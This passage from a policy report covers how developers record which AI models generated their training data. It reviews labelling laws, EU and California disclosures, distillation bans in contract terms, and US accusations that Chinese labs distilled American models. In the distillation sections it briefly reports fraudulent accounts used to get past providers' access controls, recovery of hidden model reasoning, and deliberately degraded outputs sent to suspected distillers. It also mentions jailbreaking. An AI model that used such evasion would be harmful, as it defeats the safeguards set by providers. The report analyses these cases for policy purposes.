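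Images lose their manifests too, because people who build image datasets usually resize every picture and save it in a common format. Many tools discard the manifest when they do this, and if it survives, the hash no longer matches. A screenshot doesn't include the manifest at all. Longpre and colleagues conclude that such techniques mainly suit single images, recordings and documents, and work less well for compilations. A supplier could sign a finished dataset as one file, which would protect the record until the buyer merged the dataset with something else. Statistical watermarks in the wording of a text survive copying better, but detecting them is a separate problem.

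### Do legally required labels reach training data?

Governments in the EU, California and China require AI companies to label generated content, mainly so that people aren't deceived by it. If the labels stayed attached, developers who scrape the web could use them to identify model-written material.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificial in a machine-readable way, but it doesn't require the mark to identify the model. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. It exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, so a web page that a model had only tidied might carry no mark.

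California enacted SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, rewriting SB 942 only weeks after that law took effect. The new version covers any publicly accessible generative AI system, while the old one covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it drops the requirement to offer users a visible label but still requires a hidden one. The hidden label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

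China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. They require visible labels, such as a notice at the start or end of a text, on content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in a file's metadata.

| | Content covered | What the hidden label must convey |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Audio, images, video and text | That AI generated or manipulated the content |
| California | Images, video and audio | Provider, system name and version, time and date, unique identifier |
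| China | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | That AI generated the content, the provider's name or code, and a content number |

California's label would help most with lineage, since it includes a version. But it doesn't apply to text, which is most of what language models learn from.

Text will rarely keep its labels when it is added to a dataset, because a scraper extracts the words from a page and discards the file they came in, along with any hidden metadata. China's visible notices might remain as ordinary text unless a filter removes them. If they remain, the student model might learn to end its own answers with a notice that AI wrote them.

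The labels could be more useful to developers of image models. A developer who reads each label before resizing the picture can copy the provider, system and version into a column of the dataset. A picture without a label may still have come from a model, since older pictures and those from companies outside these laws may never have been labeled.

When a developer generates data on purpose, none of these labels adds much, and the record has to come from the developer's own files.

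### A complete record for the invented firm

The firm's new model is Helpdesk 2, and the firm's earlier fine-tuned version of B is Helpdesk 1. The commercial model is P, and the open-weight model from another family is C. The firm generated all 100,000 examples in April and May 2026, and its record has one column for each source.

| Field | In-house examples | Commercial examples | Open-weight examples |
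|---|---|---|---|
| Number and share | 50,000 (50%), of which 48,700 distinct | 30,000 (30%), all distinct | 20,000 (20%), of which 19,900 distinct |
| Generating model | Helpdesk 1 | P | C-12B-Instruct |
| Version | Checkpoint 1800, with a hash of its weights | `P-2026-03-11` for 21,000 examples and `P-2026-05-02` for 9,000 | Commit `4e1a0b7` |
| Base model | B, release 2.1 | Withheld; provider declined to answer on 9 June 2026 | C-12B, release 1.0 |
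| Fine-tuning of the generating model | See the record for Helpdesk 1 | Withheld | Datasets listed in C's model card |
| System prompt | "You are Sam, a cheerful support agent…"; full text on file | "Answer formally and briefly…"; full text on file; any instructions added by the provider unknown | None; firm confirmed that the software adds no default |
| Source of the questions | Real customers, names removed | Real customers, names removed | Written by C-12B-Instruct |
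| Selection | C-12B-Instruct chose the better of two answers | Staff removed wrong answers | Keyword filter |
| Licence or terms | B's licence | Terms of service dated 1 March 2026 | C's licence |
| Basis for these answers | Firm's logs | Firm's logs and the provider's reply | Firm's logs and C's model card |

C wrote only a fifth of the examples, but the selection row shows that it also chose which of Helpdesk 1's answers to keep. Its traits could therefore have influenced 70 per cent of the dataset.

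The record also needs to describe the student model, Helpdesk 2. The firm built it on release 2.1 of B and trained it with LoRA at rank 16 for three epochs.

Helpdesk 1 needs its own record because the firm trained it partly on another model's outputs. In September 2025 the firm generated some data with E, an open-weight model it no longer uses, and bought none.

| Field | Helpdesk 1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | B, release 2.1 |
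| Human data | 12,000 customer conversations from 2024 and 2025 |
| Model-generated data | 8,000 answers written by E, release 1.0 |
| System prompt given to E | Not kept |
| E's base model | None; its developer pretrained it from scratch |
| Models that generated E's training data | Not published |
| Training method | LoRA at rank 16, two passes |

In SPDX terms, the chain from E to Helpdesk 2 consists of four links:

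1. E `generates` the 8,000 old answers
2. Helpdesk 1 is `trainedOn` the 8,000 old answers
3. Helpdesk 1 `generates` the 50,000 in-house examples
4. Helpdesk 2 is `trainedOn` the 50,000 in-house examples

Two more links, both `descendantOf`, connect Helpdesk 1 and Helpdesk 2 to B. Software can use them to detect that the student and its main teacher are closely related. If E's developer later announces a serious flaw, a search for E will also find Helpdesk 2, even though E wrote none of its 100,000 training examples.

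E wrote 40 per cent of Helpdesk 1's fine-tuning data, and Helpdesk 1 wrote half of Helpdesk 2's. Multiplying the two gives 20 per cent, but this should not be read as the amount of a trait passed from E to Helpdesk 2, because no experiment has established how much would carry over.

### How records fail

The firm nearly got P's version wrong. Its script requested `P-latest`, an alias that the provider points at whichever release is current. Partway through the job, in early May, the provider moved the alias to a new release. The firm could separate the 21,000 examples from the 9,000 only because its script had saved the version named in each reply. If the record listed only `P-latest`, a reader in December would probably look up a model that wrote none of the data.

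Open-weight models have the same problem, but it is less obvious. A developer can replace the files in a repository without changing its name, so the record for C includes a commit. Some repositories also hold several compressed copies of one model. CycloneDX's guide gives the example of a repository with four compressed copies of Qwen3-8B and uses the file name to identify one of them. When even the producer has no version number, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends marking the version as unknown.

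Missing system prompts are harder to fix. The firm didn't keep the one it gave E, and nobody can now tell whether it included a persona. Writing "not kept" is better than leaving the field empty, because a reader could take an empty field to mean that there was no prompt. A good form has separate values for "none", "unknown" and "withheld". SPDX distinguishes "none" from "no assertion", and its relationships have a `completeness` property that lets an author mark a list of generating models as partial.

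Even an entry of "none" for the system prompt can be wrong, because some models, including Qwen2.5, come with a template that inserts a default system prompt when the user supplies nothing. The firm was therefore right to check C's template before writing "none". If a prompt contains business secrets, the firm can publish its hash and keep the text private. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long prompt, but if the firm later discloses the text, others can use the hash to check whether it was changed.

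Firms probably lose good records most often by merging files. Suppose an engineer joins the three sets of examples, shuffles them and deletes the originals. The firm can still say that Helpdesk 1, P and C wrote the dataset, but not which of them wrote line 61,204. If P turned out to have a flaw, the firm couldn't remove P's examples and retrain. It also couldn't use Narang and colleagues' consensus method.

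Adding a column that names the model behind each row prevents this. *Privasis Zero*, a dataset of invented records on Hugging Face, has a column called `generator_model` with eight different values, so each row keeps its origin even if someone shuffles the file. Croissant lets the dataset's publisher mark such a column as provenance, using the same `prov:wasAttributedTo` property, so that software can interpret it without relying on the heading. The firm would want a second column for the judge.

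P's provider refused to name its base model, and a data vendor might refuse to name any model. When a supplier won't answer, the firm should write down what it asked, when it asked, and what reply it got, so that nobody later mistakes the refusal for an oversight. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group separates a record's author from the component's producer, so a buyer can document someone else's product without appearing to vouch for it.

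The firm could also ask only whether P is built on B, which is all it needs to know. A provider that won't disclose how it built P may still be willing to answer "no" to that. If the provider refuses to answer, the firm should test Helpdesk 2 as though P were a close relative.

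## Learning from what developers have disclosed so far

Several large developers have now answered California's question about synthetic data and filled in the EU's form, which makes it possible to compare the two designs. Companies reveal more about the models that generated their data when a law's questions are more precise. But none of the large commercial developers discussed below names another company's model in its answers.

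### California's yes-or-no question

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a short page covering all the generative AI systems the company offers in the state. It discloses the use of synthetic data in one sentence: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Anthropic's document is longer and addresses the law's items one by one. According to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, Anthropic also lists synthetic data only as a general category, and neither company identifies specific datasets.

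Smaller companies have volunteered slightly more. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions "synthetic distilled data" when describing the chatbot developer's proprietary datasets. "Distilled" implies that a model wrote the material, but the statement lists only Inflection as the data's owner. QuillBot's *How was your training data acquired* attributes the writing-tool company's synthetic data to internal and third-party models, also without naming them.

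All four companies acknowledge using synthetic data, so none relied on the narrow reading of California's definition that might have justified a "no". But most large developers use synthetic data, so readers learn little from a "yes".

For *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston ran Anthropic's California disclosure through Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Johnston mainly complains that the disclosure is vague. In it, Anthropic wrote that it trains on "billions of tokens" and left out the printed books it had bought and scanned. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for the EU about Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens and mentioned "acquired physical texts". Anthropic probably disclosed both facts because the EU form has size ranges to choose from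 and a box for other sources.

### How developers filled in the EU form

The EU form has one box where a developer must name any models on the market that generated training data, and another for all other generating models. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) from SpacexAI (formerly xAI), and Anthropic's summary with the shorter answers above.

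| Developer and document | Generating models named | What the developer discloses about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | "Specialized internal and third-party models" |
| Google, EU | The "Gemini 3 family" | It "may use" fine-tuned internal models and models that are not general-purpose |
| SpacexAI, EU | Grok 4.3 | "Other models", with a list of tasks |
| Anthropic, EU | None | Three kinds of model, and some unreleased Anthropic models |
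| OpenAI, California | None | It uses synthetic data |
| Inflection AI, California | None | It uses distilled data |
| QuillBot, help page | None | Internal and third-party models |

OpenAI's answer is the best in the table, but it introduces its three names with "including", so there may be others. "GPT-5.6" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI released versions called Luna, Terra and Sol. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list of EU summaries, has a summary for Luna but none for Terra or Sol. A reader following the chain back from GPT-6 Astra wouldn't know which version to look up.

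OpenAI also states in its form that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, a disclosure that is more useful for judging hidden traits. Astra therefore probably has a different pretrained base from the three named models, so they are less likely to have passed on hidden traits through unrelated text. The unnamed internal models could be a bigger concern, since some might be early versions of Astra.

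Google, by contrast, states in its form that each later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family builds on Gemini 3 Pro, and that it used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data. If Google trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on text from Gemini 3 Pro, for example, the teacher and student would share a base. But Google filed one answer for the whole family, so a reader can't tell which model generated training data for which.

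xAI's answer became more precise between versions. In July, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) named only "Grok", which could mean any of the company's models. The August version specifies Grok 4.3. The AI Office gained the power to impose fines ten days before that revision, which may have helped, though the company was also updating the form for the release of Grok 4.6. Its description of the remaining models matches OpenAI's almost word for word, including a remark about areas where training data is "comparatively scarce". Wording that fits both companies reveals little about either.

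In the box for named models, Anthropic listed only types of model: speech-to-text, language and vision-language. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) points out that Anthropic didn't list the models themselves, and scores the company's section on synthetic and other data at 31 out of 100 for completeness.

Some model-written text falls outside the synthetic data section. Anthropic reports under user data that it may train on data from its employees' use of "internal-only model versions", which could be closely related to the new model. SpacexAI trained Grok 4.6 partly on recordings of work in Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor's users can choose models from several companies, so the recordings may contain code written by competitors' models. Neither company had to name these models, because the form has no question about which models generated text in user data.

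OpenAI and QuillBot both acknowledge using other companies' models but name none. OpenAI may still have complied with the template, if none of the models it used was a general-purpose model on the market. Fear of admitting a breach of contract could also explain why some developers don't name the models they used.

### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a method for grading the EU summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of them work, asks 242 questions about each summary. It gives one grade for transparency, based on qualities such as clarity and completeness, and another for usefulness, based on how easily people can access and understand the information.

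| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| SpacexAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |

These grades cover the whole form, so they are a poor guide to how much developers disclosed about the models that generated their training data. OpenAI named three such models and Anthropic named none, yet both received a D+ for usefulness. The top grade went to Pleias, a small French developer that trained two models on a synthetic dataset it had released publicly.

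The summaries are also hard to find. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that there is no official registry and no outsider audits the answers. Maynard had to extract one developer's completed form from an app's source code.

More summaries appeared once fines were possible. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for publishing no meaningful summaries for their new models. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, researchers had found 39 summaries, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). They have since found 80, along with 46 models that they believe should have a summary but apparently don't. New releases account for some of the increase. The August review also found vague wording in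 the synthetic data section, even though the template has specific fields for it, so the threat of fines has so far increased the number of summaries more than their detail.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies also face scrutiny that doesn't depend on any law. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores large developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, from 58 a year earlier, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI 14. Training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least.

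One indicator covers how a developer acquires its data, including by generating it with models. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, xAI scored zero on this indicator because it had provided no information. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the phrase "data we generated internally at Anthropic", which could mean data written by employees, models or both.

By July 2026 xAI had answered the same basic question for the EU. Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the company ticked "yes" for all six categories of data source, including synthetic data. A legal duty backed by fines seems to have produced an answer where a public score had not. IBM has been open about its training data, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find the required EU summary for several of the company's Granite 4 models.

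### Three fallacies in transparency policy

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that rules like these rest on three fallacies: that the facts legislators require will serve their aims, that companies will report those facts accurately, and that publishing them will change behaviour. They call the resulting problems the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap.

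A law has a specification gap when the facts it requires developers to disclose can't serve its purpose. AB 2013, for example, requires developers to disclose whether their data includes personal information. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their data would need to search the dataset, and no current law gives them that right. AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data. A California legislative committee justified this requirement by citing bias and model collapse, but a reader can't assess either risk from a "yes" alone.

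A rule requiring developers to disclose the generating model's name and exact version would narrow this gap considerably, since testers and regulators could act on that information. It wouldn't close the gap completely, because hidden traits can also come from a system prompt. Shen and colleagues rank disclosures by how much a developer must reveal, and place prompts above a description of the data, at the same level as data samples. Developers are likely to resist disclosing prompts more than model names.

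Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with US food labels, which advocates often cite as a model for AI disclosure. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 per cent of products were mislabelled for vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

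California's penalties are small, at most $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff must show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, and can't collect the civil penalty. Meanwhile, a frank disclosure can help someone sue over copyright or privacy. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally choose to risk breaking the disclosure law.

This argument applies fully to generating models. If OpenAI had left GPT-5.4 off its list, probably nobody outside the company would have noticed. Competitors can sometimes act where regulators don't, as when the juice maker POM Wonderful sued over Coca-Cola's pomegranate claims. A model provider that suspects a rival of training on its outputs would have a similar motive to sue, so disclosures about generating models are better suited to private enforcement than most disclosures about training data.

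The impact gap arises when people can't use the information, or when companies respond to a rule without improving their practices. US home loans come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers. Shen and colleagues also note that after sesame became a labelled allergen, companies reported it as an ingredient more often, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. An AI developer could similarly list every model its staff had ever tried. Google's "may use" wording is already somewhat defensive in this way.

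I would expect the impact gap to matter less here.

The main readers of a list of generating models would be testers, regulators and firms choosing a model to build on, who know how to use version numbers. Firms that buy training data can also switch to another generating model, whereas a consumer may struggle to find a chatbot that wasn't trained on the whole web.

Shen and colleagues recommend a common format, a clear purpose for each rule, and support for intermediaries who can interpret the results. The AI Accountability Lab and Maynard already interpret the EU summaries, but they can only compare what companies choose to write in them.

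### Releases that name their generating models

The most useful disclosures about generating models go well beyond what any law requires. Most of the earlier examples of generating models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and phi-4, are taken from NVIDIA's public documentation for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which lists synthetic datasets individually.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, takes a similar approach with its OLMo models. To train Olmo 3 on preferences, it paired answers from Qwen3-32B with weaker answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, published the pairs, and named both models. Both models affect what Olmo 3 learns, so a disclosure form that covered only the model being imitated would miss Qwen3-0.6B.

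Disclosure takes NVIDIA and Ai2 little effort and carries little risk. Both publish much of the training data itself, so naming the generating model adds only a line of documentation. They also rely heavily on open-weight models whose licences allow this use, so naming those models doesn't reveal a licence breach. Both also benefit when other people build on their work, since NVIDIA sells chips for training models and Ai2 exists to produce research that others can repeat.

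Smaller open developers have similar incentives. The Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes them as leading the way on EU summaries. By contrast, a company that sells access to a closed model gains nothing when a competitor copies its data recipe.

### Composer 2

When Cursor announced its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that the model was built on another company's model. An outside developer then noticed a model identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection, and a co-founder conceded that the announcement should have mentioned it.

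Cursor more likely left Kimi unnamed for marketing reasons than for lack of permission, since Moonshot said the use was authorised. Cursor was presenting Composer 2 as evidence that it could build its own models, and some American business customers are wary of Chinese models. Naming Kimi as the base would have weakened the sales pitch, and no US law required Cursor to do so.

If Cursor had placed the model on the EU market as a general-purpose model, the EU form would have required it to name Kimi K2.5 as the model it modified. Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much as Kimi K2.5's, far above the one-third threshold for modified models.

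The Composer 2 case concerned a base model, Kimi, which an outside developer identified from a label Cursor had left in its own service. If Kimi had only generated some of the training data, there would have been no reason for its name to appear there, and the developer would probably have found nothing.

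## Handling contract terms that forbid training on a model's outputs

Contract terms may partly explain why OpenAI and QuillBot don't name the other companies' models that generated some of their training data. Companies that sell access to a language model usually include a distillation ban in their terms, which forbids customers to train competing models on the model's answers, so a developer who names the model may be admitting a breach.

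### What the terms forbid

A customer accepts a provider's terms by opening an account, and a developer accepts an open-weight model's licence by using the model. The table summarises terms in force in 2025. Providers revise them often, so a developer needs a copy of the version that applied when it generated its data.

| Terms | Rule on training with the model's outputs | Exceptions or limits |
|---|---|---|
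| OpenAI, business terms | No models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Classifiers and similar tools that the customer keeps to itself; fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | No use of the service to build a competing product, including by training competing models | Anthropic's express approval |
| Google, Gemini API terms | No models that compete with Google's service | None in the clause itself |
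| Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences | No improving of any other large language model | Llama itself and models derived from it |
| Meta, licences from Llama 3.1 onward | Allowed, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" | Applies only if the developer distributes the model or makes it available |
| Alibaba, licence for the largest Qwen2.5 model | Allowed, but the documentation must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" | Applies only if the developer distributes the model or makes it available |
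| DeepSeek, R1 licence | Allowed, expressly including distillation | None |

All three commercial providers ban training on their outputs only when the resulting model competes with them, and whether a model competes can be disputed. A general chatbot trained on Claude's answers clearly competes with Claude, while a model that sorts invoices probably doesn't. A customer-service model is harder to classify because the provider may sell one too.

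OpenAI's exception for its own models lets a customer fine-tune one OpenAI model on another's answers, even when the two share a base, as Cloud and colleagues did in their owl experiment. A developer can also train on the output of its own earlier models if the licence for their base allows it. Distillation bans therefore push developers towards models closely related to the one they are training and away from other companies' models, which are less likely to pass on hidden traits through unrelated text.

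### The Llama naming rule

Meta's early Llama licences forbade using Llama's outputs to train other models. In July 2024, two months before California enacted AB 2013, Meta replaced that ban with a disclosure requirement in the Llama 3.1 licence. A developer who uses Llama or its outputs to create, train, fine-tune or improve an AI model must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name before distributing it.

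Meta's rule puts the disclosure in the model's name, where it is easy to see but gives little detail. A developer who trains on a thousand Llama-written answers has the same duty as one who builds directly on Llama, and the name doesn't have to include the version or the amount of data. If the open-weight model C in the invented firm's dataset were a recent Llama, the firm would have to release its new model under a name like "Llama Helpdesk 2". A tester would naturally assume that the base model was Llama, when it is B. If a second company copied Meta's rule, a developer who trained on outputs from both companies' models couldn't comply with both rules, because each would require a different first word in the name.

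Developers don't always follow the rule that a model's name must begin with "Llama". NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron models do, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek built on Llama 3.1, begins with DeepSeek's own name. Alibaba's approach of putting the notice in the documentation works better because documentation has room for several sources and for details, although Alibaba's licence doesn't require those details.

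### The legal basis

A ban on training on a model's outputs is a contract term, so it binds only the party that agreed to it. If a vendor generates 50,000 dialogues with a commercial model and sells them, the provider can pursue the vendor for breach but may have no contract claim against the buyer. To win damages, the provider would also have to prove a loss, which is hard when the vendor paid the listed price for every answer.

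In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued that courts might not enforce such terms, partly because federal copyright law can override a contract that tries to control the copying of material nobody owns. They wrote that model developers had so far suspended some accounts but had not sought damages or court orders.

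US copyright requires a human author, as Karim (2026) explains in *Stealing the mind of a machine*. An appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. If nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers, training on them doesn't infringe it, and the provider has no copyright claim against anyone who copies them, including the vendor's customer. Text that a person has substantially rewritten may be different.

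Trade-secret law protects information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) doubts that this law covers a model's ordinary answers, which anyone with an account can get. The closest precedent in the article is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a company pursue a claim over the mass copying of its online insurance quotes. That dispute also involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code. A more recent lawsuit included a trade-secret claim over jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, but the parties settled before a court ruled on it.

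Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that a trade-secret claim would be stronger if distillers could obtain a model's full private reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered Claude reasoning that customers normally can't see. A trade-secret claim over that reasoning now looks more plausible, though such a claim is still a poor fit for ordinary answers.

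Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, merely breaking a service's terms has generally not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-misuse law. Sokhansanj thinks the Act could still apply to a distiller who returns under false identities after the provider has cut off access. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to extract records from a public website. On this view, a developer that used an account in its own name has broken a contract but probably hasn't committed a crime.

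Distillation bans also raise a competition problem. Only a few companies sell access to the strongest models, and if all of them forbid customers to build rivals, a newcomer can't avoid the ban by switching suppliers. Sokhansanj argues that turning model outputs into a kind of property would concentrate AI further in companies that already have the most computing power and user data. Competition law also limits how far providers can cooperate against distillers. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, providers share little information about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust rules allow.

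### From DeepSeek to the joint advisory

The public dispute began in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's paper on R1 acknowledges training on OpenAI's answers only where they appeared in scraped web pages.

A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its ban on commercial use in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to each laboratory through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax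 moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Some of the DeepSeek traffic shows why a provenance record needs more than the model's name. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write replies, safe under Chinese censorship, to questions about dissidents and party leaders. If a record named only Claude, a tester might expect Anthropic's usual treatment of those subjects, even though DeepSeek had asked for something quite different.

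In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memorandum committed the government to sharing information with AI companies, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable. Kratsios also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. In July, his office accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

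By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers and had counted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. The table gives its totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
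| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. The periods differ, so the table doesn't rank the companies by their rate of use.

Anthropic also found that Moonshot had passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests this way. Anyone who generated training data through Moonshot's service at the time could have recorded "Kimi" as the source in good faith and been wrong. Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid this problem.

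The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The advisory is in effect a partial provenance record for several Chinese models. For example, it lists GPT-4o as a source for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 as a source for Kimi K3.

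The dates in the record conflict. The agencies state that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or got the period wrong. Either way, a tester can't tell from the names "R1" and "V3" which releases were trained on the outputs of which American models.

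The agencies also advised American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the data is worth less. If a provider wrongly suspected a developer, the developer would record the right model and version but hold text that the model doesn't normally produce.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so the figure would miss distillers who have learned to pass as ordinary customers.

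### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, appears still to be a bill, though some accounts describe it as if it were already in force. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, as the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) confirms. Just Security noted that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill, but that it would still have to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, published on 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it.

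The bill would require federal agencies to identify foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The State Department would publish their names online. Officials would also decide whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The president could freeze offenders' American assets.

Much depends on the definition of an attack. As introduced, the bill covers unauthorised querying to train or improve another model if the querying meets any one of three conditions:

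- it gets around technical, contractual or other access controls
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- it violates terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs

Meeting any one of the bill's criteria is enough, so breaching a distillation ban would count as an attack even if the customer used its real name and paid for its access. The bill's "entities of concern" include any foreign person or company that carries out such an attack, not just Chinese ones, so a small Norwegian company could qualify by training a helpdesk model on outputs when its contract forbids it. The bill would not cover an American company that did the same.

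In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, published in July after the committee vote, Maldonado objects to basing federal sanctions on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between providers and change often. Maldonado proposes defining an attack as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Maldonado also calls for a public summary of the evidence behind each listing, because the government would probably rely on claims by AI companies.

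Officials might use the powers sparingly, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect very few additional people and entities. But a compliance officer at the Norwegian company would have to plan for what the bill permits, and would probably not recommend publishing the name of the generating model.

Sanctions could also reach developers who never used an American model's outputs directly. Just Security warns of hard questions for US firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. NVIDIA, for example, generated reasoning traces with DeepSeek-V3.2 and trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on them. If the agencies are right about DeepSeek's V3 models, some of what Nemotron learned from those traces may have come originally from Claude or GPT. Truthfully naming the model that generated the traces could therefore reveal NVIDIA's link to a disputed model.

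In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a separate, milder bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance for defending against distillation.

### Is distillation theft?

The most common reply to the American companies is that they too trained their models on text other people had written, often without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Sokhansanj makes a version of this argument, noting that frontier models were trained on open-source software, published research and the public's writing. It would be odd to let these companies train on other people's work but stop others from training on their models' outputs.

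The argument works well against treating a model's answers as property, but it is weaker as a defence of using false accounts and stolen payment cards, which is wrong whoever the victim is. The providers' unlicensed copying of books makes them less sympathetic claimants, but it doesn't make a breach of contract lawful.

Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil each other's models. If this is true, many American developers have a reason to keep private which models generated their training data.

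People also disagree about how much distillation explains the success of Chinese models. Sokhansanj noted that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did in Anthropic's February figures, yet its models were among China's best. Those figures now look too low to settle the question, since Anthropic later counted 80 times as many DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks. The three agencies, however, call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies valued the data but don't measure how much it improved their models.

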